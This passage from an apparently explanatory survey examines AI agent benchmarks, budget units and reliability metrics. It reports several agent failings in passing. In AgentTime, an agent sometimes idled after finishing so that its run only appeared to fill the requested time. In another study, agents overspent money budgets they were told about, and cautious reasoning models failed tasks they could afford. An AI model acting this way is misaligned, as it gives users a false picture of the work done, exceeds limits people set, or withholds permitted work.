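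How models rank can depend on the step limit. *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven configurations of vision-language models on five tasks in Blender, a program for building 3D scenes. The tasks include arranging furniture to match a photograph and working out where the camera stood. Under the standard limits of 30 to 80 steps, overall scores ranged from 38.6 to 50.2 out of 100.

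Zhao and colleagues also scored the agents' work at intermediate points, using limits from 10 to 150 steps. The configurations gained between 12.0 and 27.7 points from the lowest limit to the highest, and their ranking changed as the limit rose. Even the smallest gain is larger than the gap between first and last place under the standard limits.

The effect also varied by task. Extra steps raised scores on the camera task by an average of 51.3 points, with individual gains from 15.7 to 79.2. On a task about reproducing the movement of hinged and sliding parts, the change ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 6.1. Scores can fall because they reflect the scene when the steps run out, and an agent can spoil good work by continuing. Sokoban doesn't have this problem because the episode ends as soon as every box is on a target.

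Agents also differ in how much of the step limit they use. Claude Opus 4.6 used 83% of the available steps and scored 48.9, while GPT-5.4 at its medium setting used 33% and scored 48.7. A lower limit would probably reduce Claude Opus 4.6's score more. Agents may work longer on cases they find difficult, so these figures don't show that using more steps is bad in itself.

Two agents with the same step limit may not be able to do the same amount of work. Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 with identical step limits in their own program, where it scored 39.5, and in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it scored 34.6. The programs bundle image viewing, editing and checking differently, so a step in one can do more than a step in the other. They also differed in their prompts and in how they handled earlier messages, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 4.9-point gap comes from how steps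 are counted.

When a method makes several attempts, "the same budget" is also ambiguous unless the paper specifies whether the limit applies to each attempt or to the total. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave their ALFWorld agents the same execution budgets in every condition. The most successful planning method wrote several candidate plans, carried out each one separately and chose the most promising result. A limit on each candidate would let such an agent take several times as many steps as an agent with one attempt, whereas a limit on the total would not.

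### Reporting success against budget

Plotting the success rate against the step budget avoids having to choose a single limit. The simplest way to do this is to run every episode with a generous limit and record T, the step at which the agent succeeded. The success rate at any smaller budget B is then the share of all episodes, including failed ones, that succeeded with T no greater than B. To plot success against the budget ratio instead, the researcher counts the episodes in which T/L* is no greater than the chosen ratio.

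Published results sometimes contain enough information to recover part of such a curve. In Robotouille, GPT-4o succeeded on 47 of the 100 instances without waiting, and 55.3% of those successes used the optimal number of steps. Its success rate would therefore have been 26% at a ratio of 1, compared with 47% at 1.5. On the 100 instances with waiting, it would have been 1% at a ratio of 1, 8% at 1.25 and 11% at 1.5. The two headline scores alone don't show that GPT-4o often found the best plan when order didn't affect efficiency, and almost never when it did.

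The curve is easier to read with a second line showing the share of tasks that are feasible at each budget. Where the two lines are close, the step limit is holding the agent back. Where the agent's line flattens well below the other, more steps won't help, and it matters why the agent fails. A researcher can separately count the episodes that ended in a deadlock, in a loop, in a wrong answer, or with the agent still making progress when it ran out of steps. Only episodes of the last kind would clearly benefit from a higher limit.

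With the 134 unseen ALFWorld games, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way, so a small bump in a curve or a crossing between two agents' curves may be sampling error. The points on one curve come from the same episodes, though, so the rise from one budget to the next is often more certain than that margin suggests.

All of this assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit. That is reasonable if the agent doesn't know the limit, but many prompts include it. *CAST* shows the agent its remaining steps on every turn in Sokoban, while the ALFWorld instructions it prints mention no limit. An agent that knows it has five steps left may stop checking its work or take a more direct route, so the first 20 steps of a run with a 50-step limit don't show what the agent would have done with a 20-step limit.

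The Blocksworld results are weak evidence of this. GPT-4.1 solved 44% of four-step problems when its budget was the minimum needed plus a margin, and 38% when it had no limit. Removing a limit can't make a finished plan invalid, so GPT-4.1 must have written different plans in the two conditions. With only 84 problems of that length, the difference in scores could be due to chance. Even so, when agents know their limit, researchers should rerun the test at each budget instead of cutting long runs short.

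Knowing the limit probably matters most in MuSiQue, because an agent that is running out of turns can stop searching and give its best answer, which may be right even if it has confirmed only two of three facts. A Sokoban agent in the same position can do little except try to finish in fewer moves. A MuSiQue agent that doesn't know its next turn is the last may use it for another search and score zero because it never answered. Papers should therefore report whether the agent was told its limit at the start, saw a countdown on every turn or had no warning.

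## What changes when the budget is counted in tokens, money or time?

A step limit does not restrict how long a model thinks before each action, while a token limit penalises long reasoning. How much an agent can do for a fixed amount of money depends on the model and its provider's prices at the time. How much it can do in a fixed amount of clock time depends on the hardware and how many other requests that hardware is handling. Two agents' ranking can therefore reverse when the unit changes, even if neither behaves differently.

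### How the unit can change the winner

Suppose that two agents complete the same chore. Agent A runs on an expensive model, thinks briefly and takes many steps. Agent B runs on a cheap model, thinks at length and takes few. The figures are invented:

| | Agent A | Agent B | A limit that only one of them meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 24 | 10 | 15 steps: B |
| Tokens written, at 150 and 900 per step | 3,600 | 9,000 | 5,000 tokens: A |
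| Cost, at $15 and $3 per million tokens written | 5.4 cents | 2.7 cents | 4 cents: B |
| Time, at 100 tokens per second, if the environment takes 0.5 seconds to reply | 48 seconds | 95 seconds | 60 seconds: A |
| Time, if the environment takes 10 seconds to reply | 276 seconds | 190 seconds | 240 seconds: B |

The winner changes from one row to the next, and it can also change when providers change their prices. If A's provider cut its price to $5 per million tokens, A would cost 1.8 cents and become the cheaper agent.

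A token limit can count only what an agent writes, as the table does, or also what it reads. Each call to a model usually includes the whole record so far, so the model has to reread it every time. If every reply from the environment is 50 tokens long, A rereads 55,200 tokens over its 24 calls and B rereads 42,750 over its ten. B therefore uses fewer tokens than A in total, although it writes two and a half times as many.

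*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a real case of the switch between the last two rows. Six Qwen3 models of different sizes played four text adventure games under time limits. When the game replied at once, the 8-billion-parameter model scored best on one game when the limit was 50 to 120 seconds, because it was faster than the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models and could take more turns. When each reply took about 50 seconds, all the models got about the same number of turns, and the largest did best in all four games.

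Changing the limits on tool calls and tokens can also reverse a ranking. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on MuSiQue and three similar sets of questions. Each model answered a question repeatedly until its budget ran out, and its most common answer counted. With five tool calls, GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons at length, averaged 19.4% and Qwen3-30B, which doesn't, averaged 28.9%. With 20 tool calls and four times as many tokens, GPT-OSS-20B led by 33.4% to 29.3%. Its token allowance was twice Qwen's at both budgets, to make room for its longer reasoning. With equal allowances, it would probably have been further behind with five calls.

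Clock time is the hardest unit to reproduce. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and asked it to make simple decisions about laboratory samples within 45 seconds. The share of its reasoned answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% with eight requests at once to 1.4% with 56. The answers were hardly any longer, but the processor was dividing its capacity among more of them, so the average time per answer rose from 39 to 87 seconds.

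The same study shows why it is risky to estimate the effect of a deadline from results without one. Claude Haiku 5.5 met a 2.1-second deadline in 45% of cases. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point and accepting a bad one lost 1, and Haiku's answers, including the late ones, were worth an average of 0.16 points more than rejecting the sample. Multiplying the two figures predicts a gain of 0.073 per decision, but the real gain was 0.023 because the answers that met the deadline were worth only 0.05 on average, against 0.25 for the late ones. The quick answers came mainly when Haiku did no extra thinking. A token limit could have the same effect if an agent thinks longest on the tasks where thinking helps most.

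### Finishing, adjusting and predicting

An efficient agent can finish within a limit without knowing the limit exists. Changing its behaviour once it knows the limit is a separate ability. Predicting that the limit won't be enough is a third ability, which lets the agent stop early or ask for a higher limit.

A success rate under a limit measures only whether the agent finished. Researchers have to compare the same agent under different limits to test whether it adjusts to them, and ask it for a forecast to compare with what happened if they want to test how well it predicts.

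### Sokoban with 2,500 tokens

In June 2026, Lin and colleagues published the most detailed test of prediction, using five models in four environments. Their Sokoban puzzles had two boxes on an 8×8 board, with up to three moves per turn and a limit of 2,500 tokens. Their search task had a limit of 3,500 tokens and used questions from HotpotQA, not MuSiQue. The third environment was SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real software bugs within 160 turns. The fourth was a simulated electronics distributor, where the agent's decisions use up money, weeks and warehouse space. Each model made 64 attempts in SWE-bench and 128 in each of the others.

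After recording an episode, Lin and colleagues gave the model the record up to the end of the first turn, along with the number of tokens used so far, and asked how many more it would need to finish. They repeated the question for every later turn except the last, so a six-turn episode gave five predictions. The model had to answer with a range, such as 600 to 900 tokens, or with "impossible". Asking during the episode would have mixed the tokens used for predicting with those used for the task.

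For successful episodes, a range is a hit if it contains the number of tokens the model went on to use. The score also rewards narrow ranges. If R tokens remained and the range ran from L to H, a hit scores

max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R).

A range that misses the right number scores zero, as does the answer "impossible". If 1,000 tokens remain, the range 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. The range 500 to 1,500 also contains the right number but scores zero, because its width of 1,000 tokens is equal to that number.

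A separate measure, failure F1, covers the yes-or-no question of whether the model could still finish. It combines the share of "impossible" answers that were right with the share of hopeless positions that the model recognised. These are the Sokoban results:

| Model | Success rate | Average turns | Ranges that were hits | Failure F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.2% | 5.0 | 46.4% | 16.0% |
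| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 5.7 | 45.1% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.1% | 5.6 | 8.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 35.2% | 9.0 | 36.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.0% | 10.8 | 10.8% | 20.4% |

The table leaves out the average scores for ranges because at least one of them doesn't fit the formula. Lin and colleagues report 0.313 for Gemini on Sokoban, but the formula limits the average to at most the hit rate, which was 0.088.

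It is also not entirely clear what the success rates measure, because Lin and colleagues give two accounts of the budget. In their introduction and method, they write that the agents ran without one. In describing the experiments, they write that Sokoban had a cap of 2,500 tokens, and elsewhere that an episode over its cap counted as a failure. A cap is more likely, because the appendix repeats it and the failure analysis describes agents running out of budget. Both accounts could be true if the program enforced a cap that the agents' instructions didn't mention.

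With a token cap, an agent could fail by causing a deadlock or by thinking too much. A single reply could be up to 800 tokens, so an agent that always used the full 800 would run out of tokens in its fourth turn, after about nine moves. SokoBench allowed 13 times as many tokens for one answer. Qwen3 235B's 7.0% may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would play with more tokens for thinking.

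### How well did the models predict their own failures?

Qwen3 235B failed 93% of its Sokoban episodes, so always answering "impossible" would have given it a failure F1 of about 96%. It scored 20.4% because it kept predicting success. The same constant answer would also have beaten Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.2 on this measure. On Gemini's episodes it would have scored roughly 76%, not far below Gemini's 79.9%. But Gemini also recognised some of the episodes that it could still finish, with an F1 of about 44%, where a constant "impossible" would have scored zero.

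Lin and colleagues conclude that doing a task and predicting its cost are largely separate abilities. They cite a correlation of about 0.35, but they variously describe it as between success and hit rate, success and feasibility F1, and hit rate and feasibility F1. (Feasibility F1 is the average of failure F1 and the corresponding F1 for tasks the model could still finish.) Recalculating from their published results gives about 0.33 for hit rate and feasibility F1, so the reported figure probably relates two measures of prediction and doesn't involve success.

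The same results give a correlation of about 0.45 between success and each kind of prediction. That covers only 15 combinations of model and environment, because the warehouse task has no success rate. With so few points, the true relation could be close to zero or quite strong. Individual comparisons are better evidence for the conclusion. In the search task, Opus succeeded more often than Sonnet (75.8% against 71.1%), but only 23.1% of its ranges were hits, compared with 36.5% of Sonnet's.

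In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it, and the weaker models were more optimistic. In episodes that eventually failed, the models still expected success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth.

Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping an episode the first time the model answered "impossible" would save 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed episodes used. Stopping early would also lower success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped episodes would have succeeded. GPT-5.2 would save the most, but it was also the most likely to give up wrongly.

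The savings are large despite late recognition of failure, probably in part because the rule stops an episode at the first "impossible", even if the model would have changed its answer a turn later. A model that gave this answer on a random 10% of turns would stop about 65% of episodes within ten turns. The savings came mostly from the warehouse and SWE-bench. They were smaller in Sokoban and close to zero in the search task, where most of the models finished within four turns on average. The calculation also leaves out the tokens a working system would use to make the predictions.

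Training improved the model's predictions of whether it could still finish much more than it improved its predicted ranges. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on records from easier Sokoban puzzles, with one box on a 6×6 board. Its accuracy on whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were feasible, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%, and the low starting score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. The share of ranges that were hits rose from 10.5% to 47%. Reinforcement learning without prior imitation training failed completely, as the model either answered "impossible" every time or gave invalid answers.

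### A limited number of calls to a stronger model

An agent doesn't have to use the same model at every step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, trained a small model, called a router, to choose between GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 at each step of an ALFWorld game. GPT-4.1 cost five times as much per token. The tests used 200 games with at most 30 steps each, and the budget was the number of calls to GPT-4.1:

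| How the agent chose its model | 5 calls | 10 calls | 15 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini at every step | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 until the calls ran out | 49.5% | 51.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 as the router | 49.5% | 53.5% | 58.0% |
| Router trained with a small penalty for cost | 48.0% | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| Router trained with a large penalty for cost | 54.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% |

With no limit, GPT-4.1 made about 20 calls per game and solved 63.5% of them. Five well-placed calls therefore produced more than half of the improvement over GPT-4.1 mini.

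Of the two trained routers, the one that tended to make fewer calls did better with a budget of five calls. With a budget of 15, it used only about eight, and the other router did better. Both routers' instructions stated how many calls remained, but this wasn't enough to change the tendencies produced by a cost penalty fixed during training. With 200 games, differences of two or three points may be chance, but the first router clearly left much of the larger budget unused.

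Zhang and colleagues also measured success against dollar cost, without a limit on calls. Their router solved more than 63% of the games at an average of 12.5 cents each, nearly matching the success rate of GPT-4.1 alone at a lower cost. These figures leave out the cost of running the router, which makes little difference for a small router that writes one word per step but would matter if GPT-5 were the router.

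Cheap calls add up, so a limit on expensive calls doesn't cap total spending. In some games, GPT-4.1 mini cost more than GPT-4.1 because it got stuck in loops. A cheaper model can easily end up costing more when every call rereads the full record. If each step adds the same amount of text, a 30-step episode rereads almost ten times as much as a 10-step one, which more than cancels a fivefold difference in price.

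### Do agents adjust when they know the limit?

Agents can exceed a budget even when they are told how much they have spent. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fixed sum of money and tools with different prices, and reported their spending to them after every call. Strong models still often overspent by retrying failed calls or exploring without result. More advanced reasoning models stayed within the limit more often, but were so cautious that they failed to complete tasks they could have afforded.

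A program outside the model can adjust the search to the remaining budget instead. In the system that Li and colleagues built for MuSiQue and similar questions, the model explores several lines of search and rates how promising each one is. The program then chooses which to continue, with probabilities proportional to the rating raised to the power 1/r, where r is the share of the budget that remains. If two lines are rated 0.8 and 0.4, the program picks the higher-rated one 67% of the time with the full budget and 94% of the time with a quarter of it left. Using this system, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 33.8% with five tool calls, slightly more than it had reached with 20 by answering repeatedly.

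Ma and colleagues tested whether models can adjust to the clock themselves. They first measured how long each model took to answer a question with no limit, then asked for an answer in three-quarters of that time. The questions came from AIME and MATH, which are sets of mathematics problems, and from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The models could call a timer to see how much time had passed. The table shows how often they finished in time:

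| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 48.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.3% | 43.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to imitate timed solutions | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| The same, with further reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Each model's time limit depended on its own speed, so the table doesn't show which model was fastest. Finishing on time is also weak evidence that a model adjusted to its limit, because its answers vary in length and some will be short enough by chance. Many models rarely called the timer, and GPT-5.1 did so on only 8% of the GPQA questions.

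Training helped, but most of the gain came from imitation. The later reinforcement learning stage added nothing on MATH, and its gain on AIME probably amounts to two questions out of 30. The fully trained model reasoned for longer when it had more time, while the original Qwen models barely did. This is better evidence than the accuracy gains that the trained model adjusts to its time limit. Under the shorter limit, it was also more accurate than Qwen3-8B, scoring 36% against 20% on GPQA and 52% against 42% on MATH.

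### Can an agent work for as long as it is asked to?

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested a related skill by asking agents to work "for a full" period, from about a minute to 60 hours, without enforcing it as a deadline. The 222 tasks came from 18 existing tests in areas including programming, computer use and research. Each agent attempted every task with three different requested times, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

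| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86-fold | 1.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77-fold | 5.0-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18-fold | 12.1-fold |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The differences between Fable and Astra remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each model in the other's software, so they come mainly from the models.

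Astra sometimes ended on time without working for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 Astra runs that ended on time, leaving aside exam-style questions. In 14 of them Astra appeared to finish and then slept, and in another 24 it rechecked earlier work. Rechecking may be useful, but for each agent, the longest requested time produced a higher score than the shortest on only about a quarter of the tasks. On most tasks, an agent could have stopped early without lowering its score, though it would have disobeyed the request.

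### Too few tokens, too many minutes

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the three agents how long each task would take, and compared the answers with separate runs that had no requested time. Sol's forecasts were too high 83% of the time, Astra's 66% and Fable's 63%. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median running times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes respectively. Astra's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9, although when asked to work for a given time, it was off by a factor of only 1.18. Keeping to a set time evidently takes less knowledge of the task than predicting how long it will need.

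Agents seem to rely on written clues to tell how much time has passed. When Sol could see the record of a finished run, its estimate of how long the run had taken was typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other clues about time in the record, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4. For Astra and Fable, it rose to about 2.6. An agent without a clock may therefore miss a deadline even if it is willing to adjust.

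These agents usually overestimated their running time, while those of Lin and colleagues usually underestimated the tokens they still needed. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and tasks, and the estimates were collected before the work began in one study and partway through in the other. The same agent could make both errors if it assumed that it wrote more slowly than it does. Suppose an agent expects to write 6,000 tokens at 10 per second, but actually writes 9,000 at 75 per second. It will predict ten minutes and finish in two. It would exceed a limit of 7,000 tokens but finish well within a limit of five minutes.

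## What can results on these tests show about an agent's reliability?

An agent's success rate doesn't show whether it fails on the same tasks every time or unpredictably. Suppose an agent solves 90% of ALFWorld's unseen games. It may fail on the same tenth every time, in which case a user can find out which games those are and keep the agent away from them. Or it may have an independent 90% chance on every attempt, in which case it can fail any game and will solve a given game eight times in a row only 43% of the time.

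### Four parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. *Robustness* is whether it performs well when conditions change, for example if someone rewords the instructions or a tool returns an error. *Predictability* is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. *Safety* is how little harm its failures do.

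The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, changed the format of the tools' data, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was.

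In one study of models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action in a different order, and often failed tasks they had solved before. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

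Researchers could measure all four dimensions on Sokoban, ALFWorld and MuSiQue, but most published scores are only average success rates from a single condition.

| | Sokoban | ALFWorld | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat the same board | Repeat the same game | Repeat the same question with a frozen set of documents |
| Robustness | Rotate or mirror the board | Switch to the other wording of the task | Reorder the paragraphs, or make some searches fail |
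| Predictability | Ask whether the position is still solvable, and check with a solver | Ask whether the agent will finish in the steps it has left | Mix in unanswerable questions |
| Safety | Count deadlocks | Add a rule, such as leaving one drawer closed, and count violations | Score a wrong answer below "I don't know" |

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it solves the task. The score is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half succeed. With five runs per task, the agent that always fails on the same tenth of the games scores 1, and the agent with a 90% chance of success on every game scores about 0.71. An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. The score also partly depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures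 as independent of it. If the second agent's chance of success on every game rose from 90% to 99%, its score would rise to about 0.97.

One measure of robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy. This matters because small changes to a task can affect results. In ALFWorld, Jev's choices depended heavily on which of two wordings a task used, and in Sokoban, GPT-5-mini did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones.

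Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A *calibrated* agent succeeds on, for example, 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. An agent *discriminates* well if it is more confident on the tasks it solves than on those it fails. An agent that solves 90% of its tasks and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use its confidence to choose which results to check. Recent models have become better calibrated, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The study's main predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The agent that always reports 90% would score 0.91, so an agent can score high without being able to spot its own failures. In Sokoban, the models that Lin and colleagues tested mostly failed to spot theirs and kept expecting to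 finish episodes they went on to fail.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. They keep this score out of the overall average so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of its tasks still scores 0.99. Sokoban, ALFWorld and MuSiQue normally don't record severity.

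### How precise is a score of 90%?

With one attempt at each of ALFWorld's 134 unseen games, the 95% margin of error around a success rate of 90% is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 134) = 0.051,

or about five percentage points either way. The agent's true rate on games of this kind could plausibly be 85% or 95%.

Two agents that play the same games can be compared more precisely, but only if the researchers report results game by game. Suppose agent A solves 121 games and agent B solves 127. Those totals don't show how many games only one of the agents solved. If B solves every game that A does and six more, two equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time. If B solves 12 games that A fails, and A solves six that B fails, the figure is about 24%.

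An agent that solved all 134 games could still have a failure rate of up to about 2.2%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to solve about 3,000 games without a failure. A Sokoban generator can supply that many new puzzles, but ALFWorld and MuSiQue are fixed collections.

Repeating the same games does little to reduce the uncertainty in an agent's average score. Polezhaev and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B eight times on each of the 134 games. It averaged 23.8%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. With a single attempt per game, the standard error would have been about 3.7 points, so eight times as many episodes reduced it by less than a fifth. An agent's attempts at one game tend to end the same way, so repeating a game reveals little about how the agent would do on a different one, though it does measure consistency.

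### At least one success, or success every time

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k do. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task and its attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

As k grows, the first rises and the second falls, unless p is 0 or 1. Researchers average each measure over all the tasks. These three invented agents have the same success rate:

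| Agent | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Always solves 80% of the tasks, and has a 50% chance on the rest | 90% | 99.9% | 80% |
| Always solves 90% of the tasks, and never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Raising the overall success rate to the eighth power gives 43% for all three, but this is correct only for the first. To estimate pass^8 properly, a researcher has to run each task repeatedly and record each task's results separately.

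Whether pass@k or pass^k is more useful depends on the consequences of a failure. In Sokoban, a program can check a solution immediately, so a user who can restart the puzzle cares mainly about pass@k. In MuSiQue, eight attempts may include a correct answer, but a user without the reference answer can't tell which one it is. When each attempt affects a different customer, pass^k is more relevant.

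Polezhaev and colleagues don't report either measure, but their averages and standard errors are enough to estimate both for k = 2. Let m be the average success rate, and let W be the chance that an agent succeeds on its first attempt at a task and fails on its second. Then pass@2 is m + W and pass^2 is m − W. With n tasks and eight attempts at each, n times the squared standard error is approximately

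m(1 − m) − 7W/8.

For Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, n times the squared standard error is 0.121 and m(1 − m) is 0.181, so W is about 0.068. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table. The "trained advisor" is a second copy of Qwen3-4B that Polezhaev and colleagues trained to advise the agent during an episode. The MuSiQue agents searched the 20 supplied paragraphs.

| Qwen3-4B | Success rate | pass@2 | pass^2 | Chance of repeating a success |
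|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, alone | 23.8% | 31% | 17% | 71% |
| ALFWorld, with trained advisor | 49.7% | 60% | 39% | 79% |
| MuSiQue, alone | 21.6% | 31% | 12% | 56% |
| MuSiQue, with trained advisor | 46.9% | 59% | 35% | 74% |

If all the tasks were equally hard, the last column would equal the success rate. It is much higher, so the failures are largely on the same tasks. But the agents are far from consistent. When Qwen3-4B solves a MuSiQue question on its own, it has only a 56% chance of solving it again.

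Ranking agents by average success can therefore hide a difference in consistency. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reports results for 22 models on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in ordinary software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Each model attempted each task three times. DeepSeek 3.2 Thinking had a slightly higher average success rate than GPT-5.1 (35.2% against 33.3%) and solved more tasks at least once (54.6% against 43.5%). But it solved only 16.7% of the 108 tasks on all three attempts, while GPT-5.1 solved 22.2%.

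### Unable to do the task, or off course?

An agent that fails a task every time may lack the ability to do it, but one that sometimes succeeds evidently has the ability, so its failures must have another cause. Lee looked at 2,286 pairs of one model and one task. The model failed all three attempts in 65.0% of them, succeeded every time in 12.5%, and had mixed results in 22.5%.

Three attempts are too few to tell reliably whether a model always, sometimes or never solves a task. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail all three attempts about half the time, and one with a 90% chance will succeed on all three 73% of the time. Either result would look consistent, so the true share of tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails is probably higher than 22.5%.

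Lee proposes that in the mixed cases, chance leads the agent away from the usual way of doing the task. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge. For each task, Lee collected the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's *adherence* is the number of tools in both this set and the run, divided by the number in either. If the usual tools are "fetch", "write" and "finish", a run that uses those three and "search" has an adherence of 3/4.

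Across 488 pairs of a model and a task with both successful and failed runs, average adherence was 0.060 higher in the successful runs. The difference was unclear during the first half of the runs, became statistically significant only three-quarters of the way through, and grew towards the end. After an agent called an unusual tool, the chance that its next call would be unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about 18%. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually and that each departure makes another more likely.

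Both kinds of run use the same model and task, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference. In claiming that drifting *causes* failure, Lee also assumes that the randomness in a run is unrelated to whether that run would succeed. It is reasonable to think that no run starts with an advantage, but the same randomness affects everything else in the run. Misreading a file, for example, may cause an agent both to call unusual tools and to fail. Or an agent that is already failing may try unusual tools because the usual ones haven't worked, which would also produce a difference that appears only late in the run. Lee acknowledges that a hidden factor could explain both the drift and the failure.

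The failure itself may also explain part of the difference. In Lee's example, one of the usual tools writes the output file. The failed run never wrote that file, so it lacked a usual tool for the same reason that it failed. Repeated errors could also account for some of the apparent momentum. Agents called the same tool again after about 47% of errors, and one unusual tool that keeps failing would count as several unusual calls in a row.

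Lee estimates that the third of runs that stray furthest from the usual path would succeed 53.7% of the time, instead of 44.9%, if they were restarted three-quarters of the way through. Lee calculated this without running the experiment, assuming that a restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. The estimate applies only to tasks on which the model is already known to have mixed results. Restarting that late could also add as many steps as a full run, which would exceed a tight step budget.

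Sokoban and ALFWorld would be good places to test the claim that going off course causes failure. A program could pick half of the runs at random, force the agent in those runs to make a harmless detour, such as visiting an irrelevant cabinet, and give it extra steps to replace the ones it lost. Because of the random choice, the detour couldn't be a symptom of trouble the agent was already in. If these runs still failed more often than the others, going off course would itself be a cause of failure.

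### When a warning makes an agent worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to intervene when an agent seems likely to fail. They trained a small model, called a critic, to predict failure from the agent's record so far. The critic gave a step from a failing run a higher risk than a step from a successful run about 94% of the time, though that figure comes from 1,372 steps in only 21 tasks. If the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the program either added a warning to the agent's context or undid its last action and let it try again. The program could intervene up to three times in an episode of at most 15 actions.

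The table shows each agent's success rate without the critic and with the best of four versions of the intervention:

| Agent | HotpotQA: alone → with critic | GAIA: alone → with critic | ALFWorld: alone → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

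The critic did not help any agent on HotpotQA or GAIA, and it severely hurt MiniMax-M2.1's performance on both. The only statistically significant gain was Qwen3-8B's 2.8 points on ALFWorld (p = 0.014). That gain is less certain than it looks because it was the best result from four versions.

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with a simple formula. Let f be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

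f × r − (1 − f) × d,

so intervention helps only if f is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial on 50 ALFWorld games, f was about 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. Qwen3-8B failed so often that there were few successes to spoil. For an agent that fails only 10% of games, the same values of r and d would lower the success rate by 49 points.

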